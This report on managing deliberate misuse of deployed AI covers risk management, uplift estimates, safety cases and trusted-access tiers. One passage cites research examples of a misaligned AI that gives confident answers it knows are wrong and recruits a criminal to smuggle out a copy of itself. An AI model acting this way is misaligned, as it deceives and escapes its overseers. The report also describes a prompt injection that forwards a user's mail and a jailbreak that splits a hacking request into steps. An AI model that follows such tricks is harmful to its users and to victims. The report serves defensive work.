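# Preventing deliberate misuse of deployed AI systems, and building emergency shutdown into risk management

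## What deliberate misuse is and how risk management deals with it

Deliberate misuse of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means using it on purpose to cause harm or to break the rules of the organisation that runs it. The systems are mostly general-purpose ones: chatbots, coding assistants, image generators, and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. Most people use them for ordinary work, but some use them for fraud, blackmail, sexual images of people who never consented, break-ins to computer networks, or help with weapons. The organisation can seldom get rid of the harmful uses by removing the capability, because legitimate uses rely on the same skill at writing code or persuasive letters. It therefore manages the risk. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, puts obstacles in the way of misuse, watches for misuse that gets past them,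 and keeps an emergency shutdown, popularly called a kill switch, that can quickly stop all or part of the running system.

### Misuse and its neighbours

Published definitions agree that misuse is intentional but differ in the details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advice from experts from more than 30 countries, defines malicious use as using something to cause harm intentionally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, adds that the harm must be against the developer's intent. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes accidents. It also distinguishes unauthorised access, where someone breaks in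 or steals the model, from unauthorised use, where someone with legitimate access uses it for a forbidden purpose.

To be useful to an operator (whoever runs the deployed system and can change or stop it), a definition of deliberate misuse has to include rule-breaking that has not yet led to harm. The operator can find a broken rule in its own records, but the harm usually happens later and elsewhere.

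Several other kinds of harm look much like misuse from outside. An accident is harm that nobody intended from a system that worked. For example, a teacher follows a chatbot's correct instructions for a chemistry demonstration but forgets to open a window, and the class breathes the fumes. In a malfunction, the system fails. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In what security engineers call prompt injection, a wrongdoer outside the session attacks an innocent user's session. He hides an instruction in a web page, and when the user's assistant processes the page, it forwards the user's private mail to him. Lastly, an AI system may act on its own against its developer's intent, which Shah and colleagues call misalignment. Their example is a system that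 gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although the system knows, in their very broad sense of the word, that the answers are wrong.

Shah and colleagues sort such cases by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because the remedy depends on it. Better testing helps against malfunctions. Suspending the account is a sensible response to misuse, but not to prompt injection, where the account belongs to the victim. They acknowledge that real cases can be mixtures: a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. The operator also has to infer intent from a log of requests and answers, and a security consultant testing a client's network with permission can leave the same log as a criminal hacker.

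### Who can see misuse and who can stop it

The developer is the organisation that trained the model. A deployer builds the model into its own product or work, often through another company's service. Either can be the operator. A cloud host rents out the computers on which the model runs, and the user sends the requests. A regulator is a public body with legal powers over some or all of the others. These roles overlap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) names Microsoft and Google as companies that both produce AI systems and provide them as a service, and notes that customers who retrain a model blur the line between user and producer.

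Each party's options depend mainly on where the model's weights are. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and every request goes to those servers. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere.

| Party | Hosted by the developer | Inside a deployer's product | Open weights |
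|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees requests, answers and accounts; can block, suspend, go back to an older version or withdraw the model | Sees the deployer's traffic, often without the person behind it; can block requests or cut off the deployer | Sees nothing of private use; can publish a safer version and ask download sites to remove copies |
| Deployer | Has no part | Knows its own users and their purposes; can close an account or switch off a feature | Sees and can stop whatever runs on its own copy |
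| Cloud host | Knows its customer and the load on its machines; can cut them off | Has the same view and the same blunt power | Can act only on copies that run on its machines |
| User | Sees one session; can report a problem | Sees one session; can report a problem | Can run a private copy and strip out its safeguards |
| Regulator | Knows what others report or the law lets it demand; can give orders to one company | Can give orders to either company, if it has jurisdiction | Can reach companies and download sites, but hardly a private copy |

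Misuse is hardest to handle in the middle arrangement, where one company builds a product on another's model. Suppose a travel company builds its booking assistant on a developer's model. The developer may notice the same suspicious prompt arriving through fifty different products, but it may not know who typed it. The travel company knows the customer but cannot see the other forty-nine products. If the developer cuts off the travel company, it also cuts off every honest traveller. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies or to assign responsibility where the companies' roles meet, and they expect blind spots there. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that responsibility should depend on each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't fully settle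 who is responsible when one company has the information and another has the control.

Open weights raise a different difficulty because their release cannot be undone. A host can give everybody a repaired model at once, as Bengio and colleagues point out, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make anyone install the repair or recall the copies. A developer whose weights are stolen is in much the same position. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which deters casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy elsewhere and can remove its safeguards with a little further training. Open weights also let researchers examine a model closely and let a hospital or law firm keep sensitive data on its own machines, so these benefits have to be weighed against the risk of misuse.

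### The risk management cycle

The usual reference for general risk management is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), from the International Organization for Standardization. It offers guidance to organisations of any size or sector, but they cannot be certified for following it. ISO confirmed the text in 2023 and now lists it for revision. Ziosi and colleagues adopt the standard's stages for advanced AI.

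A company that runs a hosted chatbot with a tool for running computer code, for example, first sets scope and criteria: which product and users it is considering, what uses it intends, what misuses it can reasonably foresee, and how much risk it will accept. It does this before measuring the risk because, with a launch date approaching, it would have a strong incentive to judge whatever risk it found acceptable. Next it identifies risks by asking who might do what with the code tool and who would be harmed. It enters them in a risk register, a running list that gives each risk a priority, an owner and a plan. In the analysis step, it estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. In the evaluation step, it compares those estimates with its criteria and decides whether to launch, delay or restrict the product, or to reduce the risk first.

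To reduce the risk, the company adds safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder, easier to detect or less harmful. The risk before safeguards is the inherent risk. The risk that remains after them is the residual risk, which the company must compare with its criteria again. Monitoring and review continue throughout all the stages, and the company uses the findings to start the process again.

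The cycle does not specify what counts as risk. ISO 31000 defines it broadly as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes lost opportunities as well as injuries. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition from safety standards, the probability and severity of harm to people. They also do not count transferring a risk as reducing it. This seems right for misuse, because insurance may compensate the company but does not make the blackmailer's victim any safer.

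Risk management for AI is weak in its criteria for acceptable risk. US aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance at which they promise further safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

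### An adversary who adapts

Where there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues observe, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can cut risk drastically. A valve corrodes at a rate that owes nothing to the inspection schedule. People who want to misuse a model do pay attention to its safeguards, and this upsets the analysis stage in particular. Write the harm to expect in a year as

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *h*

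where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* the share of them that get past the safeguards, and *h* the average harm that each success does. For a malfunction, *p* depends on the machine and its surroundings, and last year's records give a fair estimate of next year's. For misuse, *N* and *p* both respond to what the operator does.

Suppose people try to misuse a model 1,000 times a year, and its safeguard stopped 99 percent of attempts in testing. At that rate, ten attempts succeed each year. Then someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards) that works half the time, and posts it on a forum. If everyone uses it, 500 attempts succeed each year, although neither the model nor the safeguard has changed.

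NIST calls current safeguards brittle because models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. Attackers may also put in far more effort than the testers did, and if one system resists them, they can move to a less protected one. An operator may therefore see misuse fall on its own service while total misuse stays the same. Records of past incidents are also a doubtful guide because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, many incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which favour incidents that attracted publicity.

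NIST proposes that developers allow for what attackers will learn after launch by leaving a margin of safety between the risk they have estimated and the risk they expect in the real world. The margin should be wider where the harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. Shah and colleagues instead propose making the tests easier for the red team, the people who play the attacker, by giving them full knowledge of the safeguards or deliberately weakening the safeguards they face. Neither proposal includes a way to calculate how much margin or help is enough.

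A human adversary is easier to deal with than a fault in one respect, because people can be afraid of getting caught. An operator that identifies and reports misusers may therefore reduce *N*.

### One attempt from start to finish

Any single safeguard may fail, so operators arrange several in sequence, which Bengio and colleagues call defence in depth. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into groups. The operational group includes access management, staged deployment, monitoring after deployment, and incident response and recovery.

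On a Monday evening, a man who wants to break into a hospital's payroll system opens an account with the company's chatbot. An access check first limits him to the ordinary version with the code tool, because the company reserves its strongest security-testing features for customers it has vetted. When he asks outright for a program to break into the hospital, his request is blocked by a classifier, a smaller automated system that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. He tries again, presenting the job as a classroom exercise and splitting it into small steps, and at eight o'clock he has working attack code. He posts his method on a forum, and other people start to use it.

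At six the next morning, an automated scan of the night's conversations flags his account. A human reviewer reads the exchange to check whether the flag is a false positive, meaning that the system has marked a harmless user as harmful. The reviewer finds that the flag is correct and grades the severity by how much real help the answers gave, how wide a range of harmful requests the same trick opens up, and how easily others can repeat it. The company starts with the narrowest measures, suspending the account, keeping the records and warning the hospital. These measures don't stop other people who have the method from using it, and the engineers need two days to repair the classifier.

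This meets a trigger, a condition that the company wrote down before launch: a public jailbreak that yields working attack code, with no fix ready the same day. The manager on duty has the authority to act on it. At seven o'clock she orders the code tool turned off for everyone, and by ten past it is off. This is a partial shutdown, since the rest of the chatbot keeps running, and honest programmers can fall back on a weaker model without the tool. She can give the order only because somebody built the switch beforehand. For harms that could spread widely and be hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference wants developers to ensure before deployment that humans can take over the system, reduce its functionality, roll it back or shut it down.

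The time to stop, from the start of the harm to its end, was eleven hours and ten minutes. Detection took ten hours, the decision one hour and the switch ten minutes, so a faster switch would have saved very little time.

Before the company restarts the tool, the red team tries the original method and variations on it against the repaired classifier, and the engineers check that the repair has not made it block ordinary programming. The company then restores the tool to a small group of users first, and later to everyone. Afterwards it records the case in the risk register, where the old estimate of *p* was plainly too low, and it has to reconsider whether new accounts should have the code tool at all.

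If the man had made the same attempt through the travel company's booking assistant, the developer and the travel company would have had to respond together, with the developer spotting the pattern and the travel company finding the customer. If he had downloaded open weights and run them at home, there would have been no account to check or suspend, no log to scan and no tool for the duty manager to turn off. The hospital would have had to rely on its own defences and the police.

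## Planning for misuse before launch

The duty manager in the hospital case could turn off the code tool within an hour because her company had decided before launch which events would justify doing so. To make such decisions, an operator must work out who might misuse the system, how they would do it and how much the system would help them. The operator then decides how much risk it can accept, chooses safeguards and estimates the remaining risk.

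NIST's guidelines on misuse risk (NIST AI 800-1) cover each of these steps. They are mainly for developers, but a deployer can follow the same steps for its own product. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. No final version seems to exist. In early December 2026, the second draft was still the only version listed among updates from the NIST centre responsible for it.

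### Actors and scenarios

NIST wants developers to start planning for misuse before they train a model. Since there is no model to test yet, they forecast its capabilities from similar models already in use. They also look at how often people misuse those models and how well their safeguards have held up. They use this information to write threat profiles, each of which names an actor, the chain of tasks the actor must complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would result.

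A developer may need to profile several kinds of actor for one capability, because a criminal gang and a foreign government would use the same skill at finding software flaws in different ways. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps a laboratory, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. The developer compares them on scientific skill, time, access to materials, and ability to get past a model's safeguards. A model that explains basic laboratory technique could greatly help the lone actor while adding almost nothing to what the scientist can already do.

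For the company with the chatbot and the code tool, one profile might describe a small criminal group with modest technical skill that wants to steal wages. The group has to choose an employer, break into its network, find the payroll system, redirect the payments, and move the money through bank accounts that nobody can trace to its members. The chatbot could help a lot with the break-in and with finding the payroll system, but it could do little about the bank accounts, for which the group needs accomplices. NIST likewise says of harm to the public in general that a model often helps with only some of the tasks, and that controls on the others, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, may do more to determine the real risk.

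### Uplift over other tools

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with the AI system than with the other tools available. NIST bases its guidelines on a related idea, marginal risk, which is the additional or novel risk a model introduces. If the payroll thieves can already buy a working break-in kit, a chatbot that writes an equally good one adds little. But the chatbot adds a lot if it cuts their preparation from a month to a day and they attack twenty employers instead of one, even though each break-in is no more sophisticated than before. NIST therefore asks about scale, frequency and cost as well as new abilities.

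The approach keeps a developer from blaming its model for every crime in which someone used it, but the baseline moves as new models are released. If ten developers release slightly better models one after another, and each compares its own with the one before, each can truthfully report a small marginal risk even though the tenth model gives an attacker far more help than was available before the first. An operator can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

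To measure uplift, NIST suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones if the cheap ones can't rule out a danger. A model that fails badly at one necessary step will probably fail at the whole task. An uplift study gives more direct evidence. People attempt a task with the model's help, and testers can compare their results with those of people who have only other tools. If the real task is too dangerous, testers use a safe substitute, such as making a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a weapon's. Testers should also improve the model's performance as much as they can with better prompts, extra software or further training, because an attacker may do the same.

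These tests can overstate or understate the risk. A model may do well on written questions but help little in a realistic trial. An attacker with six months may also get more out of a model than a tester with a week. The methods are still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a first draft of further guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence.

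### Acceptable risk, safeguards and residual risk

NIST tells developers to judge their plans against their own risk tolerance, which may reflect legal obligations, and to weigh the costs and benefits of each safeguard. It doesn't say how much risk is tolerable. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, lists risk thresholds first among its five requested changes. Suppose the chatbot company decides to accept $250,000 a year in expected additional losses from payroll theft. That figure is clear enough for someone to challenge, but the company chose it without involving the people whose wages are at risk.

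Next, the company looks for safeguards that act on the steps where uplift is greatest. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey by the research organisation GovAI, groups current practice into filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before launch that inform the other four. Filtering would be a poor choice against the payroll thieves, because honest programmers need the same knowledge. A classifier on the code tool looks more promising, perhaps with tighter access for new accounts.

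NIST warns against relying on a safeguard without evidence that it works, and that evidence comes mainly from red-team testing. A red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker could find out, have comparable time and money, and have no stake in a favourable result. The company should waive any terms of service that would restrict the team's testing. A safeguard that responds to an attack may still fail to stop it. In the tests reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, triggered the safeguards of four leading chatbots and got past all of them with common techniques.

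When the company estimates the residual risk, it also has to consider how it will launch the model, since the number of users and how much access they have change the opportunities for misuse. NIST suggests offering a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, so that the developer can learn from real use while it can still withdraw the model.

### Duties along the supply chain

NIST gives most of this work to the developer, which knows the model best and can act earliest. It asks cloud hosts to protect the weights from theft. Download sites and app stores should forbid misuse in their terms of service, watch for violations and report them. Government agencies can supply information a company cannot easily get itself, such as classified details of what particular groups are trying to do. Outside auditors and researchers test the developer's work.

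Deployers start from the developer's assessment and add the risks of their own product. The travel company from the earlier example would need a profile for someone who uses its booking assistant to buy tickets with stolen cards, a scheme that the developer of a general-purpose model could easily overlook. Deployers also need the developer to share what it knows about the model's risks and safeguards. NIST recommends this, but its guidelines are voluntary, so a deployer may have to require the information in its contract.

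### A worked estimate

For planning, it helps to split the last term of the earlier formula, the average harm of each success, in two, because most people who get an answer out of a chatbot never complete the crime:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that success leads to harm × size of harm

The figures below are invented for illustration. The company expects 500 attempts a year to use its chatbot for payroll theft. One attempt in 100 would succeed with other tools, and three in 100 would succeed with the chatbot's full help, an increase of two percentage points. Only this increase is used in the calculation, so the result is a marginal risk. An average theft costs the victims $200,000. Without a classifier, the chatbot gives useful help in 80 percent of attempts. The red team's results suggest that a classifier would reduce this to 5 percent.

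| Input (illustrative) | Without classifier | With classifier | Plausible range with classifier | Yearly loss across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 500 | 500 | 250 to 1,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 80% | 5% | 1% to 50% | $20,000 to $1,000,000 |
| Added chance that success leads to a theft | 2% | 2% | 0.5% to 4% | $25,000 to $200,000 |
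| Loss per theft | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 to $400,000 | $50,000 to $200,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$1,600,000** | **$100,000** | | |

The classifier cuts the expected loss from $1.6 million to $100,000, below the company's limit of $250,000. The last column shows how much the expected loss changes when one input varies across its range and the others stay at their best estimates. The chance of getting past the safeguards has the largest effect, changing the expected loss fiftyfold, compared with eightfold for the next largest.

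The classifier causes much of this uncertainty. Without it, the company puts the chance at 80 percent, and since the true figure can't exceed 100 percent, it can be at most 1.25 times the estimate. With the classifier, the estimate falls to 5 percent, and the true figure could be up to 20 times as high. The better a safeguard seems to work, the more the calculation depends on whether it really does. A single event can also make more than one estimate wrong. For example, a public jailbreak might raise the chance to 50 percent and double the number of attempts by attracting new people, which would bring the expected loss to $2 million.

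Different inputs matter most for other harms. With an engineered epidemic, the operator would have almost no record from which to estimate how many people would try to cause one, how often they would succeed, or how many people would die.

### Arguing that the safeguards are enough

An operator may also have to convince others, such as its board or a regulator, that the remaining risk is low. One way is to write a safety case. Shah and colleagues, following the UK Ministry of Defence, define this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the simplest kind, the operator argues that the model is too weak to help someone cause the harm. Once tests show that it can help, the operator has to base its case on the safeguards.

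*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), breaks the task into five steps. The operator states whom and what the safeguards must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after launch, and argues that all this is sufficient. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows these steps for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

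One way to measure a safeguard is by how much time an attacker needs to get past it, which suits an opponent who keeps trying until something works. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests answered against time spent. If a red-teamer makes suspicious requests, the developer adds a time penalty instead of closing the account, and a second team measures how long a banned user would need to get back in.

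The next step turns time into expected harm. Simplifying their notation slightly, the yearly risk in a situation *A* is

*R*(*A*) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the expected number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after an investment of time *t* is *p*<sub>*A*</sub>(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how the time that attackers are willing to invest is distributed. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant at all, and the difference is the assistant's uplift.

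Safeguards lower the risk by slowing attackers down. Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and could get ten a day from an unprotected model, finishing in 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, he needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success. A safeguard that everyone can eventually beat may still prevent most of the harm if most attackers would give up before then.

After launch, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses and may buy jailbreaks on the black market. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because novices still had months of work to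 do. They leave open how to handle harms that take only days. Payroll theft may well be one of these, since the man in the hospital case had working attack code in one evening. An operator facing such a threat needs shutdown triggers that work within hours.

The argument depends on five premises. The assistant must add serious risk only by helping novices along the route studied, so the risk from skilled attackers and governments needs a separate argument. The test requests must resemble real ones, and the red team must be at least as capable as the novices. The experts' estimates must not be too low, and the developer must react in time. Clymer and colleagues offer no evidence beyond expert judgement for several of these premises.

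The weakest premise is probably the one about the experts' estimates, especially of the number of attempts. A developer can hire a better red team, but no test before launch will show how many people will try. The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't change the number of attempts, and that the number doesn't rise after a jailbreak becomes public. An assistant that makes a difficult crime look feasible could attract people who would otherwise never have considered it. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but maintain that a developer can make all of them conservative, for instance by entering a higher number of attempts. To do that safely, the developer would need some idea of how much higher the number could be.

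### What uncertain numbers are good for

A fair objection is that such calculations multiply guesses together. The expected loss in the payroll example ranges from $1,250 a year, if every input is at the favourable end of its range, to $8 million if every input is at the unfavourable end. A company that wants to launch can find defensible inputs that justify doing so, and the result may look precise enough to discourage questions. SIIA, the software industry's trade association, made a related complaint about NIST's first draft, asking NIST to recognise the current limits on measuring misuse risk and to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed.

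Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that adding caution on top of caution can cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. A company that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to launch, and its assumptions are harder for others to examine.

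The payroll example shows how even rough numbers can help. With the other inputs at their best estimates, the expected loss reaches the $250,000 limit when 12.5 percent of attempts get past the safeguards. The company needs good reason to believe that the true rate is below that, but it doesn't need to know whether the rate is 4 percent or 6. If the red team got through in five of 100 independent attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 11 percent, just below the 12.5 percent threshold. That interval accounts for chance in the sample, but not for methods the red team didn't think of. The company would do better to spend additional money on a longer and more varied red-team exercise, or on spotting public jailbreaks quickly, than on a more exact estimate of the average theft.

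This defence works best for crimes common enough that the operator can correct its estimates as reports come in. With a rare catastrophe, the operator would learn little about whether its safeguards were adequate from years without an attack, and the harm might be irreversible by the time it learned that an estimate was wrong. The calculation can still help an operator compare safeguards against such a catastrophe, but it is weak grounds for declaring a launch safe.

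## Controlling who can use which capabilities

Access control means collecting evidence about users and using it to decide which models and tools each of them gets. Without it, someone who wants to break into a hospital's payroll system could get a code tool the same evening he opens his account, from an operator who knows almost nothing about him. Most services control access in layers. Almost anyone can use the ordinary product, and users have to prove more to get more dangerous capabilities.

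### The ordinary checks

At sign-up, an operator usually learns a user's email address or phone number, their IP address and some details about their device. It can refuse throwaway email addresses and devices it has banned before. All of these are easy to replace, and a determined person can also buy or steal an account that an honest user opened years ago.

A payment card gives the operator a name and a billing country, and the bank that issued it has probably checked the customer's identity. The operator can limit a risky tool to paying accounts and refuse cards it has already linked to misuse. Criminals get around this by using stolen cards or by getting access through a reseller who pays with his own card.

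An identity check ties an account to a person. OpenAI asks developers who use its API, the interface for other companies' programs, for a government document and compares the photo with a selfie. Developers who fail keep their existing access, so the check restricts only additional access. A forged document may pass the check, and so may a real person paid to take it for someone else. Someone who steals an account that has already been verified doesn't have to pass the check.

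Regional limits let an operator refuse service in countries where the law or its own policy forbids it. They rely on where the connection and the payment seem to come from, so users can get around them by routing their traffic through another country or buying from a reseller there. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, doesn't sell commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, bought access from resellers and used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for use in training their own models. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that Anthropic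 closed.

Usage caps let the operator see how much each account tries to use and refuse the excess. Accounts in those campaigns averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might well exceed, so a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would have hurt honest customers too. Caps therefore work best where each additional account costs real money or requires another identity. They do little against a payroll thief, who may need the system for only one evening.

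In a staged release, the operator gives only a few users access at first and monitors what they do. People who weren't approved can still gain access. In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

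### When two people send the same request

Suppose two people paste the same code from a hospital's server into a chatbot and ask for a program that exploits the flaw in it. One works for a security firm that the hospital has hired to test its defences, and the other wants to steal the hospital's payroll. If the chatbot's operator refuses both requests, the tester has to work with weaker tools, but if it answers both, it helps the thief. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell the two people apart, and asking for a reason doesn't help much, because the thief can give the same reason as the tester.

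In describing the safeguards on its general-release model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic classes exploit writing and penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) as high-risk dual-use work, meaning work that can serve legitimate or harmful ends. It argues that legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Anthropic therefore expected to block such requests for all Fable 5 users until it could limit access to people it had reason to trust. It treats ransomware differently because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do, and knowing the user's identity would not change the decision.

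A passport shows who a security tester is, but not whether the system's owner agreed to the test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals apply for looser safeguards, requires in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's equivalent allows work only on systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test. Both companies largely have to take the customer's word that a particular test is authorised, so a vetted tester who turned against a former client would still pass every check.

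Vetting gives the operator a named customer with something to lose. Under terms that OpenAI published when its scheme was called Trusted Access for Cyber, a customer must cover third-party claims if anyone uses its credentials in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives a security firm a strong reason to watch its own staff.

### One model under two names

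Anthropic now applies this distinction between strangers and vetted users to its products. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so they could find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had anything comparable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The project began with about 50 participants and added 150 more in June, including power, water and healthcare organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

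A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was available to the Glasswing partners, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so that users vetted in one field would not gain access to restricted capabilities in the other.

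Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before this release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. The capability was no less dangerous now, but Anthropic had come to trust its new classifiers enough to give the general public access. It still vetted people whose work required turning the classifiers off.

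In August, Anthropic added a way for customers to use Claude Mythos 5 without direct access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs the model on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never prompt the model, so they have little opportunity to steer it towards an attack.

Version 5.1 followed at the start of September. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* (Kelly, 2026) covered Fable, the public half of the release. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1 only to a small set of vetted organisations. In October it opened Mythos to applications through three tiers of its verification programme, the lowest of which accepts individuals. Version 5.2, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 November,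 keeps the division between public Fable and restricted Mythos, with separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Most users seem to lose little by using Fable, the guarded version. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable and 75.3 percent for Mythos on a test of scientific research by AI agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But an attacker can reach the same capability either by finding a jailbreak that works on Fable or by getting hold of a Mythos account, which needs no jailbreak. As Fable's classifiers improve, the second route becomes more attractive, so Anthropic has to guard its vetted accounts more closely.

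### How the trusted-access schemes compare

OpenAI's scheme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table gives both companies' main rules as of early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | No default limit on users; decision usually within two days |
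| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 users from a named team; background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Up to 25 users; review together with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
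| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | The strongest specialised model needs a further approval |

Anthropic includes Mythos in every tier and adjusts the safeguards to the tier. OpenAI's safeguards depend on both the tier and the model. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, for example, but GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models, keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red.

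The difference between the tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available under Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue made almost no difference for offensive work at its launch because the model itself still refused after OpenAI had removed the outer filters.

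Applicants for the stronger tiers need evidence that takes a long time or a lot of money to fake. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can get Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has existed for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can show a contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A criminal group could build such a firm, but it would have to start a year ahead and name real people on the application.

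Both companies also try to keep approved access from spreading. At most organisations, an administrator has to assign the access to particular staff or projects before anyone can use it. To limit what a thief can do with a stolen API key (a secret code that a program uses in place of a password), Anthropic has required Defense Access customers to replace keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys in that tier. Individual Daybreak users must have a physical security key, from which a thief can't copy the login secret. Those without one revert to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

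Both companies also restrict resale. OpenAI forbids customers to use Daybreak to power a product for outsiders. Anthropic lets a security firm apply separately to run Mythos on a client's behalf, provided that the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

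### Privacy, exclusion and concentration

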